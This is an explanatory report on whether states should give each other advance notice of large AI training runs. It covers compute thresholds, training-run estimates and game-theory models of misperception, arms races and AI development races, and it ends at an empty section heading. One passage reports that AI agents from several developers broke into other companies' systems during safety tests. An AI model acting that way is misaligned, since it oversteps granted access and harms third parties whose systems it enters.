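# Advance notice of large AI training runs and the risk that rivals misread them

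## What a training run is and how a rival could misread one

Advance notice of a large AI training run is a message that one state sends another before the run begins, giving its purpose, time, place and size. Governments have given similar notice of military activity for decades. European states tell one another about large troop exercises under the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules, and some nuclear powers do the same before missile tests, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for the start of a war. Whether the practice would also help with AI is an open question. A training run is the computation that produces a new AI model or substantially improves an existing one. It lasts weeks or months, occupies many thousands of chips, and happens out of sight inside data centres. A government that knows a rival has started something very large, but doesn't know what it is, may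 assume the worst.

No known agreement between states requires advance notice of large training runs. The closest is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of that meeting, which concerns human involvement in military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which concerns safety risks and human control of AI. Neither account mentions training runs. The press has only outlined the terms, so a clause on training runs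 may exist, but none had come to light by early December 2026. The evidence on whether notice would work is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from military history.

### How a training run produces a model

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. In pre-training, traditionally the longest stage, the training software works through trillions of words of text. It predicts each next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips do this at once on different pieces of text and constantly pool their corrections, so developers usually put them close together and link them with very fast connections.

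Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, as part of what developers call post-training. The developer chooses problems whose answers a program can check, for instance in mathematics or programming. The pre-trained model makes many attempts at each problem, a grading program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

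Running a finished model to answer users is called inference, and unlike training, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But inference and training can use the same chips in the same buildings. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because much of it consists of running the model to generate attempts. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final runs that produce a released model. Different companies may also share a site. A SpaceX stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes describes the model Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, while SpaceX also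 had agreements to supply computing capacity from there to a competitor, Anthropic.

Even the developer may find it hard to say where one run stops. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts only the final run of a model and leaves out the experiments that prepared for it. It also raises the question of whether the compute that went into a large model should count towards a smaller one trained on text the large model generated. Any agreement on notice would need a rule for this, because two states with different rules could both report honestly and still give very different figures.

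### How fast a run passes a threshold

Compute is the amount of calculation that a run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal or treaty duty applies. The usual figures are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and some domestic laws already attach reporting duties to them. The compute of a run is a simple product:

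compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Training uses well below 100% of the chips' peak speed because chips stand idle while data moves between them; 40% is a fair working figure. The Nvidia H100, the chip in which analysts commonly measure capacity, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 such chips deliver 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They would take 250,000 seconds, or just under three days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 29 days to reach 10^26.

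One larger site is the Memphis data centre, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s in August 2026. Three companies use it, so a single run is unlikely to have all of it, but its full capacity gives an idea of how short training times could become.

| Compute | 100,000 chips | All of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 2.6 days |
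| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 13 days |

(Both columns assume 40% use.)

A duty to send notice when a run crosses the compute threshold would thus be nearly useless as a warning. On the smaller cluster, the developer passes 10^25 on the third day, probably before the message has gone from the company through its own government to a foreign one. With a threshold of 10^26, the message would go out after a month, when the run might already be over. Notice has to be based on the compute the developer plans to use, and it has to go out before the run starts. How far ahead depends on how long the receiving government needs to read the message, ask questions and get answers. Weeks seem a more realistic minimum than days, though no state has tried it.

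A notice would need corrections as training went on, because plans change. Epoch AI considers it possible, with engineering effort, to add newly acquired chips mid-run, and a later round of reinforcement learning could push a model over a threshold long after pre-training ended. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but cost puts a rough limit on the length of a run. Epoch AI judges runs of more than about nine months uneconomic, since a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, would get more for the money.

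The threshold also determines how many notices there would be. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more for which it could not rule this out. One of the 33 is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100s could now carry out dozens of runs of that size at the same time. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore make notices routine, and a rival would soon stop reading them closely.

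### The largest runs with a public estimate

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI put the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest in September 2026. The figure for Grok 3, the model before it, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million, but warns that these estimates rest on company statements that are often vague.

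It is odd that the record has not changed, because Epoch AI puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about fivefold a year. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) named the same model and figure a year earlier, in September 2025. A real pause in growth may be part of the explanation. Developers had found that reinforcement learning brought large gains for little compute, and Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI expected the growth to resume.

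OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the Stanford University institute that compiles the yearly AI Index. Outsiders can instead estimate compute from test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. When Epoch AI checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Epoch AI did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which do extra calculation while answering and so score higher than their training alone would suggest.

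Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, show how imprecise such numbers can be. The list from mid-2025 gives its training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A few months later, Epoch AI used an illustrative figure of $200 million for the model's pre-training and thought the true cost might be close to, but below, that of Grok 4. At roughly Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million would buy more than twice the compute in the list.

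No good public estimates exist of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not disclose parameters or training details. Stanford HAI maintains that outsiders can estimate training compute independently and that it has continued to rise. That is reasonable for the trend across many models, but an estimate for one closed model may be off by a factor of five. With an error that large, an outsider cannot reliably tell a run of 10^26 FLOP from one that equals the record.

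### What advance notice is, and what it is not

An advance notice might state that on 1 March a named company will begin a twelve-week training run at a named site, using 100,000 chips and about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to produce a general-purpose commercial model. Such a notice is a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that lowers the fear of attack by making behaviour more predictable, without limiting weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted, traces the popularity of these measures to the Cold War and discusses crisis hotlines as one version for AI.

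People easily confuse notice with incident reports, verification and limits. An incident report describes an unplanned event after something has gone wrong, whereas a notice concerns a planned one. Verification means checking by inspection, sensors or records that a declaration is true. A notice includes no such check, so the company in the example could be training something quite different from what it declared. This gap is central to American scepticism about any deal with China. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said of Chinese commitments that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A limit forbids runs above a certain size or under certain conditions, whereas a developer who sends a notice remains free to go ahead. Notice is therefore easier to accept than a limit, but a rival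 who dislikes what it contains gains only the information.

### Three possible errors

Misperception is a wrong belief about what a rival can do or intends to do. Governments have begun to discuss this danger with AI. Bessent wanted the new US-China dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A rival could misread a training run in at least three ways.

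A government may mistake a rival's routine training run for an attempt to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other side could neither catch up nor resist. The political climate makes this mistake more likely. Associated Press describes both countries as vying for a decisive advantage in AI, and Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads "wins". A government that believed the decisive run had begun might rush its own programme and skip safety tests, sabotage the rival's data centre or, in the extreme case, consider a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later.

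The size of a training run is a poor guide to how useful the resulting model will be. GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than its successor GPT-5, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says its release was widely seen as disappointing, while GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding. A foreign analyst who had ranked OpenAI's runs by size would have worried about the wrong one. A notice giving only a FLOP figure would not have corrected the mistake, but a statement of the run's purpose might have, if the analyst believed it.

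In the opposite mistake, a government hears of no large run, concludes that its rival is holding back, and feels deceived when a powerful new model appears. At present, hearing nothing is almost no evidence of restraint, because the leading companies routinely keep their runs private. A large gain in capability also does not always need a large run. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, about $2 million of the newer kind of post-training could substitute for some $180 million of pre-training. Work on that scale could stay far below any plausible threshold for notice. A notice scheme might make this mistake more common, because states that expect a message before every large run will be tempted to treat the absence of a message as proof that nothing is going on.

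Lastly, an accident can look like an attack. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported cases in which their AI agents, models that act on computers by themselves, broke into other companies' systems during safety tests, according to the Ukrainian news report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (LB.ua, 2026). If the victim were a Chinese bank or an American power company, its defenders would see an intrusion from a rival's network and would have little reason to suspect a failed test. Advance notice cannot warn of an accident, so an incident report is the more obvious remedy. But if the defenders already knew that a foreign company was training and testing a new model that week, they could at least consider an accident as an explanation.

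## What theory says about warnings that reassure

### Reciprocal fear

Two governments can both prefer peace and still attack each other if each fears that the other is about to strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) compares them to a householder and a burglar who meet downstairs at night, each with a gun. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and so may shoot first. The householder can work this out, which gives him a reason to fire, and the burglar can work that out too.

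Schelling turned the story into a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one costs h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. With h below 1, both sides like peace best. But there is some probability p that the rival will attack anyway, through irrationality, by mistake or because it secretly prefers war. A government's two options are then worth:

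waiting = (1 − p) − p × h

attacking = (1 − p) × h

Waiting is better as long as p is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a government should wait until it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If h is 0.8, it should strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%. Whether a government should wait therefore depends on the value of surprise as well as on how hostile the rival seems.

Fear doesn't grow step by step in this game. If both sides know both probabilities, and both are below the line, each can see that neither has a reason to strike first, and the danger stays the same. If either probability is above the line, both sides attack for certain. Schelling had to add something to make fear grow gradually. One candidate is nervousness. A frightened man is more likely to shoot, which frightens the other man and makes him more likely to shoot as well.

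The other candidate is an imperfect warning system, which may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse. On a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will order its operators to react to weaker evidence. It is then more likely to attack on a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Analysts who watch a rival's data centres face the same trade-off. An advance notice is like a message that seagulls are coming, because it is meant to keep analysts from mistaking a harmless training run for a threat.

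### The security dilemma

Fear can also drive rivals into a long competition without any attack. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. A state arms for its own defence, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in reply, and the first state takes the reply as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 reappraisal of his work, points out that the model explains how states with compatible goals can still end up at war.

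According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Training runs do badly on the second condition because the chips, buildings and power lines are much the same whether the model will answer customers' questions or break into foreign networks. Stating a run's purpose in the notice is an attempt to tell rivals what they can't see from the equipment.

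### Why governments do not simply tell each other the truth

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states that misjudge each other often can't correct the mistake by asking. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could find a deal if they shared what they knew about their forces, but each would gain by misrepresenting what it knows.

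Fearon then let one state announce, before its rival made a demand, which interests it would fight for. If the state loses nothing by making the announcement, it will make whichever one leads to the smallest demand, true or not. The rival knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Unless the rival picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand as it would have without the announcement, and the risk of war stays the same. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. The German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

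Secrecy can be as great an obstacle as bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russians' mistake. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast about the quality of the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

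An advance notice of a training run is mostly cheap talk, meaning a message that a liar could send as easily as an honest sender. A developer can write "this run will produce a commercial model" whether or not it is true. The sender of a notice wants to look harmless, whereas the state in Fearon's game wants to look tough, but in both cases the receiver has difficulty telling whether the message is true. Senders also face a version of Japan's problem, because the details that would make a notice convincing, such as the exact site and the training method, are the ones a competitor or saboteur would most like to have.

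*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), by contrast, presents a model in which an adversary's cheap talk can change what a threatened state believes about that adversary's intentions. Threatened states in the model can find new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. Fearon also allows an exception for states that meet often enough in similar situations to build a reputation. Notices of large training runs might go out several times a year, so a government that lied in one would risk its credibility in the next. That risk would do little to reassure a receiver that fears a single decisive run, because the sender would no longer need a reputation afterward.

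Fearon describes a second cause of war, the commitment problem, which better information cannot remove. Two states may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both causes to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, and rates the commitment problem as more serious. If that is right, a state might fully believe a notice and still fear what the sender will do once it has the model.

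### How cheap talk can avert an arms race

Probably the best theoretical support for advance notice comes from Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their game, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. The payoffs for one of them are:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | μ − c |
| Do not build | −d | 0 |

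Here c is the government's own cost of building, which its rival does not know. The loss from facing an armed rival without the weapon is d, and the gain from being the only one to have it is μ. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than any possible c, so every government would build if it were sure that its rival would. They also assume that μ is small, so nearly every government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would. The few governments with a cost below μ build whatever the rival does.

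These few can be enough to start an arms race. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1.2 and μ is 0.05, so that 5% of governments always build. Faced with a 5% risk that its rival will build, a government will also build if its own cost is below about 0.11, which raises the share of builders to 11%. More governments build in response to an 11% risk, so the share rises to 17%, then 25%, then 34%, and reaches 100% at the ninth step. Every government then builds, though all of them would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however small μ is, whenever the share of governments with costs below c is at least c/d for every value of c.

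Now each government may first send one of two messages, Dove or Hawk, neither of which binds it to anything. If everybody sent Dove, the message would be worthless. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing, in which governments choose different messages:

- "Normal" governments, which have high costs, send Dove and mean it.
- "Very tough" governments, which have the lowest costs, also send Dove, because it gives them the best chance of arming alone.
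- "Fairly tough" governments, with costs in between, send Hawk, because they mainly want to avoid guessing wrong about what the rival will do.

If both governments say Hawk, neither builds, since each knows that the other would rather match restraint than arm alone. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal governments hold back and very tough ones build. Most importantly, the messages now separate the fairly tough governments from the normal ones. Fear of a few aggressors had spread through the fairly tough governments to everybody else. A normal government that hears Dove now faces either another normal government or, occasionally, a very tough one, and it is willing to take that risk.

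If the governments that always build are sufficiently rare, the probability of an arms race falls from 1 to almost 0. "Sufficiently rare" is a demanding condition, though. With the same illustrative costs as before, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give these results:

| Share of governments that always build | Chance that neither side builds, without talk | Chance that neither side builds, with talk |
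|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 43% |
| 1% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 85% |

This equilibrium no longer exists when the chance that the rival is truly aggressive exceeds about 8%. Other assumptions about costs would give other figures, but a government that puts the chance at one in ten should not expect too much from friendly messages.

Very tough governments also benefit from the arrangement, because they can arm while a normal rival trusts them. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British and which Hitler did not intend to respect. They show that talk alone cannot rule out such deception without bringing the arms race back.

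The result also fails if the advantage of moving first is too large. Baliga and Sjöström quote Jervis's argument, from a 1976 book, that in 1914 each continental power expected a major military advantage from striking first, so that even a country content with the status quo felt pressure to attack. When μ is large, most governments build regardless of what they hear, so talk is useless. For AI, μ may be small enough for notices to help if political leaders see advanced AI as one more useful technology, but it is too large if they expect whoever is ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

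Both sides in the model send messages and act, so it fits an exchange of notices between Washington and Beijing better than it fits a one-sided gesture. The messages are informative only because some governments choose the unfriendly one. A treaty that made every government send the same reassuring message would destroy that information. Rivals might then learn more from a government that openly refused to give notice than from one that signed and sent the standard text.

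### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that reveals a sender's intentions because a sender with other intentions would not accept the losses it could bring. Much of the theory concerns signals of resolve. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Slantchev (2004) argues that a state has to pay for mobilisation whatever happens, and that mobilisation also improves its chances in a war. Such signals can convince a rival that a state is ready to fight, so they are unsuitable for a state that wants to look harmless.

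To reassure a rival, a peaceful state has to act in a way that an aggressive state couldn't copy without harming its own plans. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, published in 1997, in which "greedy" states want war and "security seekers" want peace. A state's early decisions about arms can show its rival which kind it is. Restraint is more convincing than a promise of restraint, because a greedy state that held back would give up the means for the war it wanted.

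Schelling had similarly argued that a state may benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its rival, or even from paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compares the states to business partners who distrust each other, so each puts his own padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

Notice of a training run might reassure a rival more if it came with a fixed delay before the start, or with permission for foreign inspectors to read the site's power meters. A delay of a few weeks would cost a commercial developer some revenue, but a government that hoped to surprise its rival would lose much of the advantage it wanted, since the rival could use the time to prepare.

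Rivals have more reason to believe a notice if they can check it. Schelling thought that in most crises it would not be enough "just to tell the truth", because the other side would need evidence. He distinguished inspection that catches the guilty from inspection that lets the innocent prove their innocence. The second kind can be easier, because the innocent party wants the inspectors to succeed. For instance, a bomber crew on a harmless flight could show itself on the other side's radar.

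This partly answers a limit that Baliga and Sjöström set on their own result, which is that cheap talk can't solve the problem if a faulty warning system causes it. That limit holds for a bare assurance of peaceful intent, but analysts can check a notice that names a place, a date and a size against what they observe, and a match gives them a reason not to raise the alarm. They still wouldn't know the purpose of the run.

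### A worked example

A rival can use probability to work out how much a notice should change its mind. In an illustrative example, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is hostile. A hostile rival shows large computing activity 90% of the time, and a benign one 30% of the time. Out of 2,000 such rivals, 180 of the 200 hostile ones and 540 of the 1,800 benign ones would show large activity. A government that sees large activity should therefore put the chance of hostility at 180 in 720, or 25%.

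Now suppose that 95% of benign rivals and 50% of hostile ones give notice of their large runs. Notices come from 513 benign rivals and 90 hostile ones, so the chance that a rival that gives notice is hostile falls to 90 in 603, or 15%. The silent rivals are 27 benign ones and 90 hostile ones, so the chance that a silent rival is hostile rises to 90 in 117, or 77%.

If hostile rivals always give notice as cover, much as an army can announce an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, all 180 of them join the 513 benign senders. Suspicion after a notice is then 26%, slightly higher than before, because the only rivals that don't give notice are a few benign ones. The table adds two variations.

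| Benign rivals that give notice | Hostile rivals that give notice | Suspicion after notice | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 15% | 77% |
| 70% | 50% | 19% | 36% |
| 95% | 10% | 3% | 86% |
| 95% | 100% | 26% | 0% |

The calculation gives zero in the last row because only benign rivals ever stay silent there, but no intelligence service would rely on that figure.

A short formula covers all these cases:

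odds of hostility after notice = odds before × (share of hostile rivals that give notice ÷ share of benign rivals that do)

Notice reassures only if the fraction in brackets is below 1, and it reassures more as the fraction gets smaller. The wording of the message matters in the formula only to the extent that it makes a false notice harder to send.

### What must hold for notice to inform

Silence is a strong warning only if benign developers give notice almost every time. If their rate drops from 95% to 70%, silence becomes a much weaker warning because more harmless runs go unannounced. Even at 95%, nearly a quarter of the silent rivals are benign. They may have missed a deadline or used a different rule for counting compute, but their silence looks the same as a hostile developer's.

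Notice of a training run can reassure rivals only if hostile governments sometimes fail to give it, or give notice that an observer can recognise as false. They have no reason to do either if giving notice has no downside and nobody can check it. A delay before the run starts, inspection, or a reputation worth keeping would give them a reason. The absence of a notice is informative only to a government that can detect the run by other means.

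The change in suspicion also has to affect what the receiver does. Suppose, to simplify, that a hostile rival will certainly attack. Under Schelling's rule from the burglar game, if surprise is worth 0.8, the government strikes when its suspicion exceeds 20%. Large activity alone would raise suspicion to 25%, and a notice would lower it to 15%, preventing a strike. If surprise is worth only 0.5, the threshold is 50%. The government would have waited anyway, so the notice changes nothing, but a missing notice raises suspicion to 77% and may provoke an attack on a rival that merely forgot to send one.

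A notice scheme also cannot lower suspicion on average. In the example, 84% of the rivals with large activity give notice and 16% do not. Suspicion is 15% for the first group and 77% for the second, and the average weighted by those shares is the original 25%. The scheme sorts rivals into a less suspicious group and a more suspicious one, and whether that makes war less likely depends on what governments do about the more suspicious group. In some models, better information raises the risk of war.

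## What theory says about warnings that alarm

A notice can do harm even if it is true and its receiver believes it. A government that learns its rival is only slightly ahead may race hastily, and one that learns its rival will soon be far ahead may attack. Either government might not have taken that risk without the notice.

### Racing against a rival of known strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where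 e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team therefore holds back as long as

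s ≤ Δ ÷ e

When e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.8 can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the lead is 0.2, the leader has to cut safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

Teams that know only their own capability behave differently. A weak team takes risks because it is probably behind, while a strong one can afford to be careful. The dangerous winners are then the weak ones, and a weak team usually wins only if its rival is weak too. Teams that don't even know their own capability can't tell whether taking a risk would help them, and they are the most careful of all. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

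| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With full enmity, learning the rival's capability never lowers the risk, and it nearly triples the risk when µ is 4. With half the enmity, it lowers the risk when µ is small and raises it when µ is large. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour sharing information when enmity and µ are both low and keeping it private otherwise, though they concede that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

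The race model gives a reason not to tell a bitter rival exactly how strong one is. A notice of a training run reveals much less than that, because it gives the planned compute, which is a poor guide to how good the AI model will be, as GPT-4.5 showed. The race model also leaves out the main benefit of notice, which is preventing a war over a misread project, because no team in it attacks another or mistakes a harmless project for a threat.

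### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and leave room for luck:

chance of winning = exp(m × own score) ÷ [exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, a state has little reason to cut corners because doing so barely improves its chance of winning.

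Making capabilities public can have opposite effects in this model. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up, but states that find they are close cut their safety drastically. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publicity is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The added danger can be slight when m is high, though. If the better performer always wins, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk just below 50% in this example, whether capabilities are public or private.

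Disclosure therefore helps most when small leads matter little, and hurts most when hostile rivals are close and a small lead almost guarantees victory. It's hard to say where AI falls between these cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as states grow more certain of how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what building a bomb required, and the race became more dangerous. Developers of large AI models can partly predict what they will gain from more compute, which suggests a more decisive race (a high m). But a cheap new training method can overturn the ranking of developers, as it did in 2025, which suggests a lower m.

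Disclosing a large gap doesn't always reduce the danger either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that may use a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a weak laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces the danger between mildly hostile states and increases it between very hostile ones.

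Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the missile race, but because he offered no evidence, the boast only frightened the Americans into building faster. By 1961 they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A developer that exaggerated the size of a training run could alarm its rivals in the same way.

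In the space race, the Soviet Union did supply evidence by launching the satellite Sputnik, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test of the theory. Sputnik was launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast and alarmed the same government, so the effect of a public demonstration is hard to separate from that of an unsupported claim.

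### What governments do when they can't see

Secrecy can be more dangerous than disclosure that alarms a rival. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study power shifts that a state causes by investing in its military. If a rival can see the investment, its threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of any investment.

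This is a strong argument for openness, since a rival that can see every large training run has no need to attack on suspicion alone. But in Debs and Monteiro's model, openness keeps the peace because the threat of war deters the investment, not because the rival is reassured. A company that trains models for paying customers will want to go ahead anyway, and the threat may not be believable if the company's own country has nuclear weapons. A government that fears such a threat has a reason to leave its most alarming run out of the notices.

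Not knowing what rivals are doing can also make a race harder to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies advance a technology while the risk of a shared disaster grows. When this risk is high relative to profits, each company would stop if its rivals stopped. If they can't observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will give up first. Notices of new runs would help a little, though a company that sends no notice may have continued in secret. Fear of a hidden rival also helped start the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recall.

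Other work suggests that some uncertainty is harmless or even useful. *Peaceful Uncertainty* challenges the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and war is less common but still occurs. If that's right, a notice announcing a sharp increase in capability could remove uncertainty that had been helping to prevent war.

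False certainty is a separate danger. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's military promotes peace when the information justifies it. But he argues that leaders and advisers often overrate their information, which can make war more likely. He expects this error most often where diplomats have no part in the estimates or leaders have no combat experience. A notice that puts a run at 3 × 10^26 FLOP would encourage the same mistake, because the figure looks like a precise measure of the rival's strength.

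### The access that proves compliance

A government that doubts a notice will want to check it. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to check its rival's compliance may also expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. This trade-off is worst when observation from outside isn't enough and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work goes on side by side.

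In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were valuable, but they also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two governments did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required such inspections.

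The difficulty of the trade-off depends on the technology. Daley borrows Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a building full of commercial secrets to find out which.

An AI data centre falls between the two. It is large and uses a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence analysts. To check whether a run stayed below a compute threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The answers would also reveal how fast the country can gather computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Notice alone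 avoids most of this exposure, but only because it provides little of the evidence an inspector would need.

### A US-China duty to declare large runs

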